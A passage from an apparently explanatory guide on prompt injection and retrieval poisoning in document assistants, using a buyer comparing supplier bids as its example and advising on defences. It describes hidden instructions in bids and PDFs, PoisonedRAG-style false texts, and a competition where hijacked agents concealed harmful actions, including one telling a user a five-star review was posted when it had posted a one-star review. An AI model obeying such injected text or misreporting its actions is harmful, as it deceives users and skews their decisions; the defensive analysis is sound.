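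An answer can be riskier than any one of its sources. Suppose a notebook holds 50 documents, and each independently has a 0.2% chance of carrying an injected instruction that works. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5%. An answer therefore deserves no more trust than its least trusted source, and may deserve less if it draws on many untrusted files.

Users also need a way to regain trust in an answer, or they could never act on one drawn from untrusted documents. In *ClawMMU*, only the owner of the data can raise its authority. The buyer can do much the same by checking a figure against the original bid. Asking the assistant whether the figure is correct does not restore trust, because the assistant has still read the same files.

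### Where the influence has limits

When a model reads all the bids together, any passage can affect any part of its answer, and nobody can yet trace which passages did. The only sources that can be ruled out are those from which the tool retrieved nothing. The buyer usually cannot tell which sources these are, because the citations may omit passages that the model received.

No known defence limits how far an untrusted document can influence a free-form answer, but some designs that restrict the form of the answer do. Training and detectors make successful attacks less frequent without ruling them out, and CaMeL controls the assistant's actions rather than the claims in its answer. But if an assistant compares bids by having a separate model read each one and fill in a fixed form, a malicious bid can falsify only its own form. Notebook-style tools do not normally work this way, though a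 patient user can imitate the design by hand.

### What the answer gives away

Dziemian and colleagues' public competition is the best evidence on whether users can notice an attack, because most scenarios required the agent's reply to hide the harmful action. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and every score had to be above 7.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its reply also met these criteria about 53% of the time. For more resistant models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the share was between 24% and 46%. In one example, a user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. An injected instruction in another customer's review made the assistant post a one-star review and tell the user that the five-star review was online.

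So a user who reads the reply carefully has only a fair chance of noticing something wrong. The shares might be lower in ordinary use, where some attackers will not bother to hide the attack. They might also be higher for document assistants. The shopper could find the false review on the product page, and most agents keep a log of their actions, although it is usually too long for people to check. But a biased comparison of three bids involves no separate action, so a log would not reveal it.

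Assistants sometimes volunteer what they have found. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an experiment with two PDFs of a school algebra quiz. They looked the same on the page, with five problems and an optional challenge, but the second also contained invisible text, including a sixth problem, a request for any AI system to name its maker and version, and a line from *The Shining*. Howard gave each PDF to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

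With the ordinary quiz, neither assistant added a sixth answer. With the altered one, both solved the hidden problem correctly, though neither identified itself or repeated the line from the film. Both mentioned in their answer sheets that the problem was not on the visible page. Codex wrote that it was treating notes addressed to AI systems as content and not as instructions, but it still solved the extra problem.

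Both assistants seem to have recognised the text that looked like a command to an AI system, but they did the sixth problem because it looked like part of the homework. Bidder C could try something similar by hiding in its bid an extra evaluation criterion that only C meets, such as having an office in the buyer's city. An assistant might then score all three suppliers on it. A careful buyer would notice this if the assistant also explained where the criterion came from.

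Howard ran each combination only once, so the experiment cannot establish a rate. It does show that hidden text can change an answer without the assistant concealing it. However, the quiz contained no instruction to keep quiet, whereas participants in the competition were trying to make the assistants conceal the hidden text's influence. The buyer may therefore get a warning, but cannot rely on getting one.

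### Documents have always contained lies

An injected instruction can distort what an assistant reports about other documents, whereas an ordinary lie usually affects only the claims that a reader attributes to the liar. If supplier C writes in its bid that supplier A delivers late, the buyer sees that the claim comes from a competitor and discounts it. But an injected instruction in C's bid can make the assistant report that A admits to late deliveries in its own bid, or leave out A's delivery guarantee. The buyer then has no reason to discount the answer, because C does not appear to be involved.

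People who read several independent sources themselves have good reason to trust a claim more when the sources agree on it. Agreement is weaker evidence when an assistant reads the sources together, because an instruction injected into one can make the others appear to agree. The apparent agreement is then no more trustworthy than that one source.

The difference is one of degree, because an assistant can drop an attribution without any attack, turning C's complaint about A into a plain statement about A. Injected instructions make this error more likely and direct it at a particular competitor.

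### What would remain if injection were cured

Even if a model never obeyed instructions in documents, Bidder C could still mislead it with false statements. Mu and colleagues explain that false text can change an answer in a system that uses retrieval only if it resembles the question closely enough to be retrieved and is convincing enough for the model to use it instead of what it learned in training. They attribute the success of such attacks partly to models relying too heavily on retrieved text.

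In an early demonstration, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), researchers added five false texts for each target question to a collection of 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the system gave the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), this attack works only if the false texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the retrieved passages. The later paper introduced an attack that needs just one false text per question. One version uses a language model to rewrite that text so that it works more generally.

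*PoisonedRAG* tested models including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, so its success rate may not apply to current ones. A better model might notice that one text contradicts many others. But a lie is much harder to detect when nothing contradicts it, as is usual with a bid. C's own document may be the only source in the notebook on C's delivery record, so C could mislead the model without adding enough false texts to outnumber accurate ones.

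Attributing each claim to its author helps against this sort of lie. "C promises in its bid to deliver within ten days" is true even if "C delivers within ten days" is false, and the buyer can decide how far to trust the promise. So the buyer should ask what each supplier claims about delivery instead of which supplier delivers fastest. An assistant that ignores injected instructions could answer this question reliably even if every claim in the bids were false. The buyer has to learn from C's previous customers whether C keeps its promises.

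### When rarity is a good enough reason to relax

For most everyday questions, injected instructions are too rare to matter. Ordinary mistakes by the assistant are a much better reason to check its answers.

The buyer has more reason to worry. Suppose an injection succeeds in one tender in 167 and makes the buyer choose C, whose offer really costs €926,800, over A, whose offer costs €900,000. The buyer loses €26,800 each time this happens, or about €160 per tender on average. That would justify an hour or two of checking per tender, but not a week. If ten times as many bids were hostile, the average loss would be about €1,600.

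Nobody knows what share of bids are hostile, and it probably depends on the size of the contract. A supplier that would not risk its reputation for a small order might risk it for one that keeps the company in business. An average over all tenders therefore understates the risk in the largest ones, where a wrong decision also costs the most.

The buyer does not need to know how often attacks happen, because checking the answer against C's price clause will reveal a wrong figure whether an attacker or an ordinary mistake produced it.

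### Citations that few people open

Citations let readers compare a claim with its source, but they help only if people open them. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports on 900 American adults who let researchers record their browsing in March 2025. When Google showed them an AI summary, they clicked a link in it on 1% of visits.

Many of those searches were probably trivial, but people also open few citations when asked to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine AI assistants. Even with ChatGPT, where the students used references most, they hovered over about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%. They still mostly rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5.

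People describe themselves as more careful than this:

- In a survey of 1,000 regular AI users by Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, 947 said they verified answers some of the time, 39 never and 14 always.
- In a 27-country survey for the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of all respondents said they often or always clicked through from a chatbot to the original news. Only 9% used chatbots for news at all, so this is more than two fifths of the users.
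- In a British study, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer, according to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*. The study was for an association of publishers, who lose money when people do not click.

The Pew figure and the students' clicks record what people did, while survey answers can be distorted by poor memory and the wish to look careful. None of these studies covers notebook-style tools. Someone choosing a supplier would probably open more citations than someone looking up why leaves change colour, because they have the bids at hand and more at stake. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 38.9% gave the importance of the subject as a reason for checking.

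Citations may also reassure people who never open them. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Reeves reports that about a third of users feel no need to click if they completely trust the source. Users might therefore be especially unlikely to notice when an injected instruction makes the assistant misreport a respected source.

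How often a chatbot cites sources is not a good guide to its accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared chatbots' citation rates with the accuracy of their answers about the news. GPT-5 had the second-highest citation rate, 97.8%, but came fifth in accuracy with 85.0%. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate, 84.7%, but came third in accuracy with 93.7%.

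Citations help users find false statements about a source, but opening every citation would not reveal a clause that the assistant left out or a source that it used without credit, like the EchoLeak email. To find omissions, a user has to start from the source.

### Keep the bids apart

Before asking anything, the buyer can prevent some of the harm by keeping the private note with the budget ceiling in a separate notebook from the bids. An instruction in a bid then cannot make the assistant reveal the note or use it to C's advantage. The buyer can use the notebook of internal documents more freely, provided everything in it comes from people the buyer trusts.

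The buyer can easily undo this separation by accident. If the buyer adds the assistant's summary of the bids to the internal notebook, they also add any instructions or false figures that survived in the summary. The summary looks like an internal document because the buyer's own assistant wrote it. Måløy's attack on Word spread between reports in this way. Under Biba's rule, the summary should keep the same integrity level as the bids.

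If all three bids are in one notebook, C's text could still affect how the assistant handles A's and B's prices. Giving each bid its own notebook prevents this and also protects much of the comparison. The buyer asks the same questions in each notebook, for example about the annual price, later increases, delivery times and penalties, and puts the answers in a spreadsheet. C can then falsify only its own row.

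The buyer should start a new conversation for each bid if the tool cannot keep the bids in separate notebooks. The model's input usually includes earlier questions and answers, so an instruction in C's bid could still affect what the assistant later writes about A.

This method has two weaknesses. Some questions require reading the bids together, such as whether A's warranty covers a fault that B's excludes. The buyer can ask for each warranty clause separately and compare them, but that becomes tedious with long documents. The buyer also has to think of the right questions. If the buyer doesn't ask about leaving the contract early, the spreadsheet will not show that C charges a large fee for it.

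### Take the suspect source away

If the buyer has already compared all three bids in one notebook, a quick test is to repeat the question without C's file. If the first answer criticised A's delivery record and the second did not, C's bid is a likely cause, and the buyer should look for the criticism in A's own documents.

Repeating the question only once can mislead, because the same model may answer it differently each time. The buyer could ask five times with C's bid included and five times without it. Suppose the criticism of A appears in all five answers with the bid and in none of the others. If the bid made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 252 chance that the five answers containing the criticism were all ones given with the bid.

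A clear difference does not prove that C cheated. The assistant may have called A slow only because C promises faster delivery, which is a fair comparison. Or it may have repeated a criticism that C made openly in its bid. The buyer learns from the test which source to examine, but still has to find out why that source changed the answer.

Even if the answer about A and B stays the same when C's file is removed, C's file may still contain a hidden instruction. The instruction may only praise C or hide its fees, and the answer without C's file has nothing about C to compare. The buyer also has to suspect the right source. Leaving out each source in turn takes three extra questions for three bids and 50 for 50 sources, and it could still miss two hostile files with the same instruction, because removing one leaves the other in place.

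### Go back to the files

For every figure that could change the decision, the buyer should open the cited passage and read the text around it. A price may be correct but apply only to the first year, and that limit may appear in the next sentence.

To find omissions, the buyer has to start from the bid and check whether its clauses appear in the answer. Searching C's file for words such as "increase", "index" and "termination" takes a few minutes and does not depend on the assistant. Checking clauses at random is less effective. If C's bid contains 20 commercial clauses and the assistant has left out one, checking five at random finds the omission only a quarter of the time.

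Hidden text requires another check, since Howard's two quizzes looked the same on the page. Copying all the text in a PDF into a plain text editor removes the colours and font sizes and can reveal a sentence that the page did not show. If the assistant displays the text it extracted, that version is better to check, because different programs can extract different text from the same file.

The buyer often cannot read the whole source. At 250 words a minute, 500,000 words would take about 33 hours. Searching for "AI", "assistant" and "evaluator" is faster but misses instructions that use other words or languages, as well as ordinary-looking sentences that a supplier could defend as advertising. The buyer can ask the assistant to report any hidden instructions, but the model that Shilov and colleagues tested missed most of them.

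The buyer can also print the bid, scan it and run text recognition on the scan. This removes most text that was invisible on the page, but not the visible instruction on page 140. Text recognition can also misread a digit, so the buyer should still take the prices from the original.

### Do not follow the answer's links

Clicking a link in an answer can send data to an attacker or open a fake login page. If an answer includes a request to sign in again, the buyer should close the answer and go to the service in the usual way. The buyer should also check any phone numbers or bank details in an answer against a source outside it. For example, if Bidder A's account number appears to have changed, the buyer should confirm the change with a known contact at A, using a phone number from an earlier letter or contract.

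This protects the buyer's accounts and money, but it has no effect on the ranking. An answer without any links can still favour C.

### Check the decision independently

An independent check must get its information from somewhere other than the assistant. A second assistant is only partly independent. It might catch an ordinary mistake by the first, but it reads the same files, and in the competition many attacks that worked on one model also worked on others. A colleague who reads only the assistant's summary is not independent. Ideally, the colleague reads the main terms of the bids before seeing the ranking, to avoid looking only for evidence that confirms it.

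The check can be short if the buyer first works out what would reverse the decision. Suppose the assistant reports that C charges €280,000 a year for three years with no increases, while A charges €900,000 in total. If C's price rises by a fraction g each year, the two offers cost the same when

280,000 × (1 + (1 + g) + (1 + g)²) = 900,000

which gives g ≈ 0.07. So if the first-year prices are correct and A's price is fixed, A is cheaper whenever C's price rises by more than 7% a year. The buyer should confirm both prices in the bids and read C's clause on increases, where the true figure of 10% reverses the ranking.

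Such a calculation covers only the terms the buyer has thought to include. A fee for leaving early or a limit on C's liability could matter more than the annual price, and a short check of three figures would miss it. For a large contract, someone has to read the commercial terms of each bid in full. The buyer can also ask every supplier to confirm its total price, increases and exit costs in a signed form. A supplier can still lie on the form, but the buyer then has the false statement in the supplier's own words and under its name.
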